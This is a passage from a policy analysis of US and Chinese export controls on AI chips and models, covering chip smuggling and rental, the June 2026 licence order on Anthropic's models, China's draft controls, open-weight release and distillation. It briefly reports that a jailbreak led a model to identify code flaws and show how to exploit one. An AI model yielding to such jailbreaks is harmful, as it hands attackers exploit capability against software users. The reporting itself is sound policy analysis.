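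It was simpler for Chinese companies to rent chips from foreign companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the Diffusion Rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was among the largest customers of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a smaller deal. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat paid about $100 million for 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in GB200 racks, and INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, used them. Indosat bought the chips from a Californian server builder partly owned by a blacklisted Chinese company.

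INF Tech could use the chips without owning or importing them. Under the new rule, Indosat's purchase would need a licence on two separate grounds, because the chips were going to Indonesia and because their combined TPP was nearly eight times the threshold.

The largest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its size depends on what one counts:

| Source | What it counts | Amount |
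|---|---|---|
| Customs records analysed by Bloomberg | Nvidia hardware that reached its Malaysian subsidiary | At least $4.6 billion, about 136,000 chips |
| Fortune | Nvidia shipments allegedly passed to Chinese companies | Over $7.5 billion |
| CyberScoop | Reported deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia | $12 billion |

The Bloomberg figures come from Dubitsky's *Nvidia* (2026), a commentary hostile to the company. The Fortune figures come from Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026), and the CyberScoop figures from Johnson's article. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found that no charges were public by 1 December and that most of the account of the official inquiry came from unnamed officials.

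Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, which the rules then allowed, so much of its business may have been legal. The criminal question is whether some chips also went to China. Ang reports that Indonesian officials who inspected a Megaspeed site found unused server racks without the chips, which suggests that the chips were never installed there. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Neither report establishes where the chips are now.

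If Chinese developers used the chips in Malaysia or had them in Shanghai, the controls failed to deny them the compute. The location matters more for a prosecution than for judging the controls. Enforcement was also slow. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, but Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list until June 2025.

Renting left the United States with more control than smuggling did, because the US government can pressure a data centre in Malaysia to drop a customer but can do very little about smuggled chips in Shanghai. If the new rule makes legal renting difficult, some customers may pay more for smuggled chips, and the government would then know less about who is using them.

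### How short of compute China is

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset of AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese companies had begun to reveal less about their clusters. Epoch counted clusters by location, so chips in Malaysia that served a Chinese customer did not count as Chinese. China's developers probably had more than a 15 per cent share, though still much less compute than their American rivals.

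Chinese developers have described limited computing power as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek's late-2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of the team's computing resources, while OpenAI could put a massive amount into research.

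DeepSeek's statement is consistent with the recorded sizes of training runs, and it appeared in a technical report that otherwise presented the model as a success. A company could still have reason to blame a shortage of chips, either to argue for looser export controls or to excuse a weak model.

The controls account for only part of the shortage. American technology companies spent about nine times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025 as China's big cloud providers did. The Chinese companies spent less partly because they couldn't buy the chips they wanted, and partly because they had less revenue and less access to capital. Nobody has shown convincingly how much each factor contributed.

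The formula for the wait between two training budgets gives a rough idea of how much the controls could matter. Suppose, as before, that effective compute grows 24-fold a year. If Chinese developers would have had three times as much compute without the controls, their absence would have shortened the lag by:

ln(3)/ln(24) ≈ 0.35 years, or about four months

If developers would have had only 50% more chips without the controls, the estimated delay is about seven weeks. Both estimates assume that developers would have used the same share of the extra chips for training as they did of their existing ones. On these assumptions, the controls may explain a sizeable part of the measured lag, but they could not have caused a gap of several years.

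### Efficiency and home-made chips

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive, and DeepSeek-V3 is their best example. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chips with deliberately slowed connections, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A cluster of 760 H100s could have completed the same run in about five months, so even the new threshold for rented chips would not have prevented it.

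Some of this work was clearly a response to the controls, because the slow connections existed only to satisfy American rules. But developers with plenty of chips also benefit from using them efficiently, and American companies were improving their methods at the same time. DeepSeek published its techniques, so richer rivals can adopt them and the gap between them hardly narrows. The techniques do help smaller developers everywhere, including those in latecomer states.

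The other argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's computing power. If the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received were at least as powerful as the H100, they had about as much computing power as 170,000 910Cs, so this one foreign buyer may have acquired nearly as much computing power as Huawei could produce in a year.

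Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Even if Huawei succeeded, those chips together would have only about a sixth of the computing power of the chips that Saudi Arabia's planned data centres could hold.

Some of Huawei's output depended on foreign manufacturing. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced more than two million of the main processor parts for Huawei's chips, after intermediaries hid who the customer was. Each 910C uses two of these parts, so there were enough for about a million chips. The November rule's tighter checks on chip factories address this kind of deception.

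Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, as India's PARAM engineers once did. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but uses nearly four times as much electricity. This approach is workable for a country with plenty of electricity, but it does not solve the chip shortage because it needs more than five times as many chips.

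China wanted its own chips well before the 2022 export controls, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, but the restrictions on chipmaking equipment made it harder for Huawei's suppliers to produce enough. So far the production shortage seems to matter more, although a protected industry could become a much stronger competitor over ten years.

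Selling H200s to China was meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chip designs. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), concludes that the sales help Chinese developers train frontier models in the short term but do not change China's push for its own chips. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, the export cap would allow it to sell half a million to China. Those chips would have slightly more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei plans to produce in 2026. But Beijing can approve only some imports or require companies to buy Chinese chips as well, so the number of H200s that reach China depends on both governments.

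The controls have probably widened the compute gap a good deal and the capability gap by a few months. They probably also sped up some Chinese work on efficiency and chips, but so far not by enough to offset the loss. This judgement is least certain for chips, where the full effect could take a decade to appear.

### What third countries lose

The five countries that now need licences face restrictions because someone might send their chips to China. They are not accused of building dangerous AI. The new requirement has been in force for less than three weeks, so there is no evidence yet of its effect on their AI programmes. Their first responses were cautious. Ang reports that Singapore defended its reputation and began discussing the details with Washington, while Indonesia asked its industry about the likely impact. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data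 centres.

The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes calls in Malaysia for guidance on the licences. The uncertainty also affects companies elsewhere. Nvidia has warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Data centres that expected Chinese tenants may have to find other tenants or leave some chips idle. Governments that tolerate evasion risk American import restrictions.

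The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over local ones. An American cloud company in Malaysia can bring in chips without a licence if the reports are filed, while a Malaysian university or start-up has to apply for one and wait. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) similarly argued that the Diffusion Rule would favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign providers.

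A government that can't easily import chips may rent them from an American company, but this defeats part of the purpose of a national programme, because it leaves the government less protected against interruptions like the one Anthropic's foreign customers suffered in June. It could buy from Huawei instead, but Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's chips to go to customers in China. Unlike with open-weight models, a state that loses its American chip supplier has no equally good alternative.

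The size of an order would be a better guide to risk than the buyer's nationality alone. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received about 136,000 chips, while Abu Dhabi's entire government cloud has a little over 4,000. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough for 26 copies of Kimi K3 at Moonshot AI's recommended minimum of 64 chips each. A similar exemption now would cover many public services in the five countries.

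But smugglers could exploit it by setting up dozens of small companies. To catch them, officials would need to know who owns each buyer and check that the chips are still where they should be. US senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips after export. Tracking would also help honest buyers if it let officials relax the licensing rules.

The burden of a licence requirement also depends on how quickly Washington grants the licence. A two-week wait would hardly affect a programme that takes a year to build a data centre, but after a nine-month wait, the chips could be out of date when they arrive and the ministry's trained engineers could have taken jobs elsewhere.

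### Compute and models that are already public

Chip controls do almost nothing to stop people from misusing a model that anyone can download. Kimi K3 ran on 32 H100s in Hyperstack's test. Without a licence, the new rule lets a data centre provide up to 760 H100s to companies from China and other embargoed countries, which is enough to run 23 copies. Criminals need far less computing power. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing for each version, and the hackers behind the South Korean bank attacks probably accessed their main model through a reseller. The rule also doesn't restrict a gang with no link to an embargoed country.

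A chip shortage could matter more for misuse on a very large scale, because a state that wants to watch millions of people or attack thousands of organisations at once has to run many copies of a model for a long time. But its security services can claim the chips they need ahead of ordinary companies, so the shortage would affect businesses and hospitals first.

The controls have more influence over the next model. China's developers publish the most capable open-weight models, so if a lack of chips holds them back by four months, everyone who depends on downloads may wait about four months longer. Attackers without another source would get new hacking skills later, and defenders with access to closed frontier models would have more time to prepare. But the delay would hurt latecomer states that depend on the same downloads for their own defence. It would be shorter if an American or European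 developer published a comparable model first.

Controls might even encourage developers to publish their models' weights. A Chinese company that can't get enough chips to serve foreign customers can release the weights and let other companies host the model, gaining users abroad without using its own chips. This fits Lin's account of how serving customers strained Alibaba's resources, but it can't be the main explanation for China's openness. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, two months before the H800 ban, and Meta published Llama with no comparable shortage of chips.

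## Controls on models and the dispute over open release

Chip controls influence who can train new models. In June 2026 the US government also restricted the use of two finished models, and in October China proposed export controls on its own companies' models. Neither measure applies to weights that are already public, which many latecomer states rely on.

### The June order

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details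 of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported, but its older models stayed available.

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The immediate cause was a jailbreak. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised concerns about it. The law firm Steptoe writes that the jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

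This was weak evidence for a worldwide shutdown, because defenders also need to find flaws. Four days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. But GLM-5.2 was much worse at those tasks than even the older Mythos Preview, so a working jailbreak of the newer Anthropic models could have given an attacker capabilities that no downloadable model offered.

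Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. On 14 June, critics published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by AI Village, a group of AI security researchers who helped draft the letter, accepts that states may regulate their companies but asks for a more transparent process.

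The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring wider access the next day. Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested.

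OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same time, but only to some 20 organisations approved by the White House. Steptoe notes that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process permanent.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Sending a model's weights to another country is plainly an export. American rules also treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls.

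Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably isn't a release. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology isn't one. Mayer Brown says companies had relied for years on the bureau's opinions that remote use is not an export.

The government could reply that a foreign developer can train a copy of a model on its answers, a method called distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code, which a programmer writes, from its object code, which a computer runs. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

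The amounts of text involved also weaken the distillation argument. A user receiving a million tokens a month would need more than 8,000 years to collect the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude. Ordinary use therefore gives away very little of a model's ability, and a rule against distillation could target huge volumes and linked accounts instead of excluding every foreigner.

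The export lawyer Loveless makes the broader case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern capabilities like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses. This is a good argument for controlling who receives the weights, but it doesn't show that receiving a model's answer is the same as receiving its weights.

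The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. An explanation of how to build a restricted missile part, for example, could need a licence. On that theory, the government could restrict some answers to some people, but the June order covered both models entirely.

The order also relied on a military intelligence rule that applies to particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the order covered all foreign persons, including civilians in countries such as Canada. Its other basis was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require licences for every foreign person. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests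 that the department did not clearly have that power.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which restored users' access to the models but left the legal question open. The November rule on rented chips mostly avoids that question because it requires a licence for supplying the chips rather than for each use of them.

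### What the shutdown meant for dependent states

The order's weak legal basis did not protect foreign governments, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court case can take months. The order also treated allies like everyone else, whereas the Diffusion Rule of 2025 had exempted 18 of them from most limits on chips. The first organisations the government exempted were American, so a Japanese water company had to wait longer than an American one with the same need.

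Some governments already valued models they could hold themselves. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". Strong new Chinese open-weight models appeared just as the American models went offline. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations points to a conflict in American strategy, which promotes the spread of American AI to gain influence abroad while restricting the most advanced closed models.

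One interruption is too little evidence to judge how often others will happen. Suppose a ministry lost its hosted model for 19 days every two years. It would be without the model 2.6 per cent of the time, and a weaker downloaded model could handle letters and translations well enough during those days. An interruption during a cyberattack would be much more serious. Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to use two suppliers and practise switching to a local model would cheaply keep routine work going, but would only partly solve the problem of losing the hosted model during an attack.

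### Why American law leaves published weights free

American export rules exempt most software that anyone can freely obtain. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exemption to the constitutional protection of free speech. The exemption is also practical, since a licence requirement can't keep a file from foreigners once anyone can download it. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for Fable 5 because the model had so many users. This argument seems weak, since none of them could obtain a copy.

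In 2024, the government considered making an exception for powerful models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied the risks and benefits of open-weight models at President Biden's request. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), it concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, test new models and be ready to act if the risks grew. The strongest open-weight model at the time was Llama 3.1-405B, so the report is a poor guide to the risks of models that can build exploits by themselves.

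In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule introduced the first American control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights, because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Like Goodman's lower limit for supercomputers, this second threshold would have risen automatically as better open-weight models came out.

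Because of the exemption, a developer would have needed a licence to send a controlled model's weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to release them to everyone. This inconsistency mattered less while the most powerful open-weight models were well below the threshold.

The Trump administration did not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 the bureau removed the whole control on weights, including the special exemption for published ones. Published weights remain uncontrolled because they no longer need that exemption and the general one still applies. Congress or the bureau could write a new rule against publishing certain models, but it would probably face a free-speech challenge and could not recall existing copies.

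### China's draft of 16 October

China's proposed export controls are stricter on private transfers of model weights than on hosted use. In a Ministry of Commerce announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. Twenty-three of these concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

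Fourteen of the 40 technologies would be banned from export and 26 restricted, meaning that exporters would need a licence. The restricted group includes models trained with 10²⁶ operations or having 2 trillion parameters. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) treats the limit on parameters as the main news for AI, and it will probably matter first. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would exceed it. The limit on training is much further away. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, and by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter, a model like it would reach the limit only after learning from:

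10²⁶/(6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is about 16 times as much text as South Korea's A.X K1 was trained on. The largest Chinese training run of 2025, for Qwen3-Max, used about 15 per cent of the operations allowed.

In iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson explains that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using a Chinese company's hosted model doesn't count, but installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad does. The American order and the Chinese draft therefore differ most in how they treat hosted use:

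| How a foreign user gets the model | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's website or app | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| As a private copy installed abroad | Licence needed | Licence needed for restricted models |
| By downloading newly published weights | Did not arise, because both models were closed | Automatic licence for the developer |
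| By downloading weights that were already public | Not covered | Not covered |

With an automatic licence, the ministry approves the export almost as soon as the company reports it. Chinese companies could also use one to install restricted models on their own cloud systems abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable.

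It is less clear how the ministry would treat a published model that is good at hacking. The draft bans the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restricts the export of technology for finding software flaws. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and the model can also build exploits. A successor might qualify for an automatic licence as an open release, or officials might decide that it contains banned technology. The ban also covers models trained on key sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

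The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. But companies have had to register certain exports since 16 October, and must continue until the final catalogue takes effect. They must register before selling a listed technology, licensing it for use abroad or letting its owner come under foreign control. The requirement also applies to deals already under way. Companies must report the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. Publishing new weights under an open licence may count as licensing them for use abroad, though this case does not appear in the announcement.

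Most latecomer states would notice little at first. A school could keep using DeepSeek's chatbot, and a clinic could keep its downloaded model. The developer of an unpublished Chinese model would need a licence to give a health ministry a private copy only if the model contained restricted technology. The spokesperson promised more help with exports for joint projects among members of the China-sponsored World AI Cooperation Organization. Some states may find it hard to accept both this help and American offers, since a draft State Department letter would ask members of the American-led Pax Silica group to stay out of rival initiatives.

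### Why Beijing might still restrict open release

In July, China's commerce ministry discussed tighter limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. CNAS (2026) reports that the options included barring public release. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference that countries should encourage open source, but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. CNAS saw the October draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models.

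The China scholar Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently considered the risks acceptable. The releases showed that China was close behind the United States and brought attention to start-ups seeking investors and staff. Foreign users may also buy Chinese cloud services, and cheap models put pressure on American companies to lower their prices.

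Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy. People in China have to identify themselves to go online, the state watches the main platforms, and a strong model would do little to help dissidents reach the public unnoticed. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason to end it. That argument has looked stronger since GLM-5.3 was released, two weeks after the article appeared. The October draft also gives attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason for controls.

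The draft would let officials review strong models before publication but would not ban them. Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply, even though it isn't doing so now. If so, a latecomer that relies on future Chinese releases faces a risk similar to the one Anthropic's customers discovered in June, except that it could keep the models it already had.

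China also has a diplomatic reason to keep releasing open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation cites official plans that promise to help developing countries build AI capability. It also describes an academic article that presents open-weight models as a "digital public good" but discusses unusually openly what China expects in return. A sudden ban on open release would undermine China's offer to developing countries.

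### An American alternative

The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models compare them with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about both companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well. The government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee fears that models will be even harder to trace than the equipment.

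The committees investigated for seven months and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies choose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and performance, and that no American open-weight model competes on the same terms. They recommend building an American model that does, finding out where Chinese models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation and agreeing on rules with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record in November 2026, adds that the committees would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An industry letter in August had already argued for American open weights.

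Banning government contractors from using these models could protect agencies from hidden flaws and unreliable suppliers, but not from an attacker who had downloaded the same model. The comparison with Huawei is also weaker than it looks, because the committees themselves write that replacing a model can take months, while American carriers have needed years to replace Huawei equipment.

An American open-weight alternative would create some of the danger that the committees describe, because anyone could strip its safeguards just as easily. The committees also write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in some areas, especially cybersecurity. They cite GLM-5.3, which matched a model announced about five months earlier, though on Barry's broader index it lags by six to seven months. Either lag is short enough to worry about, but the evidence does not show that the lag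 has disappeared.

One compromise would be to publish American models only if they are no more capable than the best models already public. Latecomer states would get a second supplier, and attackers would gain little they couldn't already download. Developers would have to compare dangerous skills separately from general ability, since a model with an average general score could be the best in the world at biology. The limit would rise with each Chinese release, so it would not slow the overall increase in risk. Buyers would have less reason to choose an American model that was never better than its rivals, unless they trusted its supplier more.

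### Controls on distillation

The House committees believe that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models through false accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a user is. A developer collecting 100 billion tokens in six months, at a million a month from each account, would need about 17,000 accounts. American developers could make this harder by checking who pays, limiting unusually heavy use and sharing lists of suspicious accounts.

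The lawyer Joe Khawam has proposed sanctions that would tighten in stages if Chinese companies kept distilling American models. Another article in Lawfare replies that sanctions, blacklists and prosecutions do not remove the reasons for copying. While American officials discussed penalties, Chinese cities competed to support AI companies, for example with vouchers for computing power. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3, which supports the doubt about penalties.

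Measures against distillation are still worth taking if they impose little burden. The earlier calculation suggests that ending distillation completely would lengthen the lag by a few months at most, giving defenders some useful time. But developers should avoid checks that a small company in Kenya can't pass. A strict identity check could drive honest foreign customers to Chinese models while a well-funded developer finds another proxy.

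Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. No such control would take a model away from someone who already has it. Plausible chokepoints include unpublished weights, which someone still has to send, and large chip shipments. Controls on companies that host models are less promising against misuse, because an attacker can rent chips and load a published model without those companies' help.

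### Releasing models in stages

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes tiers of access instead of a choice between keeping every model closed and publishing everything. Developers would make a model more open only after a rigorous risk assessment and evidence that it is safe. For example, a developer might release a translation model straight to public download but keep a model that could write new exploits on monitored servers until defenders had prepared.

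Tiers make sense because a developer that discovers a dangerous skill late can still restrict a hosted service, but can't recall published weights. Agreeing on the tests is difficult. Özcan and colleagues found that countries and developers had no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. A company that wants attention from customers can choose easy tests, as can a government that wants to help its own companies.

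Both countries already use a loose version of this approach. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders months of access to a strong model, while Z.ai gave partners early access to GLM-5.3 and then published the weights. The exceptions of 26 June also put defenders first, but they went to American organisations. A defender-first policy limited to such organisations does little for the latecomer states that most need help, and could leave their networks as the easiest targets when attackers catch up.

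Each foreign defender that receives the weights adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose every recipient has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent, and with 200 it is 87 per cent. Hosted access avoids this risk because the recipients never hold the weights, and it also lets the developer cut off any recipient that misuses the service. A government's cybersecurity team in Ghana or Vietnam could test its own networks this way. It would need a guarantee that Washington wouldn't switch the service off partway through, and the events of June make such a guarantee harder to believe.

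Defenders who get no early access should also receive some information. A developer can tell software makers about the flaws its model finds and delay publishing the weights until users have installed the patches. This does little to protect locally written systems, which is a reason to include national teams in the scheme.

### When one supplier holds back

Opponents of restraint argue that it mainly gives the market to another supplier, as it did when China began selling armed drones. An article in Lawfare accepts that controls on a model with strong hacking skills could be justified, but warns that denying access may speed up the loss of America's lead. It reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic on the model-routing service OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

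These figures show how quickly developers can switch models. They are weak evidence that American restrictions caused the switch, because much of it happened before the June order and Chinese models were also much cheaper. The article also cites the narrowing capability gap as a failure of chip controls, but without them the gap might have narrowed by a few more months.

The objection is most persuasive when an equally capable model is already available to download. If an American developer withholds its model in that case, attackers will use the other one, and a foreign ministry may come to depend on the other supplier. The objection is less persuasive when a model can do something dangerous that no public model can. Withholding that model gives defenders time to prepare before someone else publishes a comparable one. The developer loses sales by withholding it, but can recover some of them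 by selling hosted access.

Restraint would last longer if both the United States and China practised it. AsiaOne reports that the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, along with a channel for reporting incidents. They could start by exchanging test results on hacking and biology before either country's developers publish a model. This would not require them to agree on chips or on which companies should win customers abroad.

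An agreement between the two suppliers could leave latecomer states worse off. These states would have more time before new attacks arrived, but they would lose the stronger models they now get for free, and the suppliers would have less need to compete for their loyalty. In return, they could reasonably ask for hosted access for their defenders and advance notice before either supplier withdraws a service.
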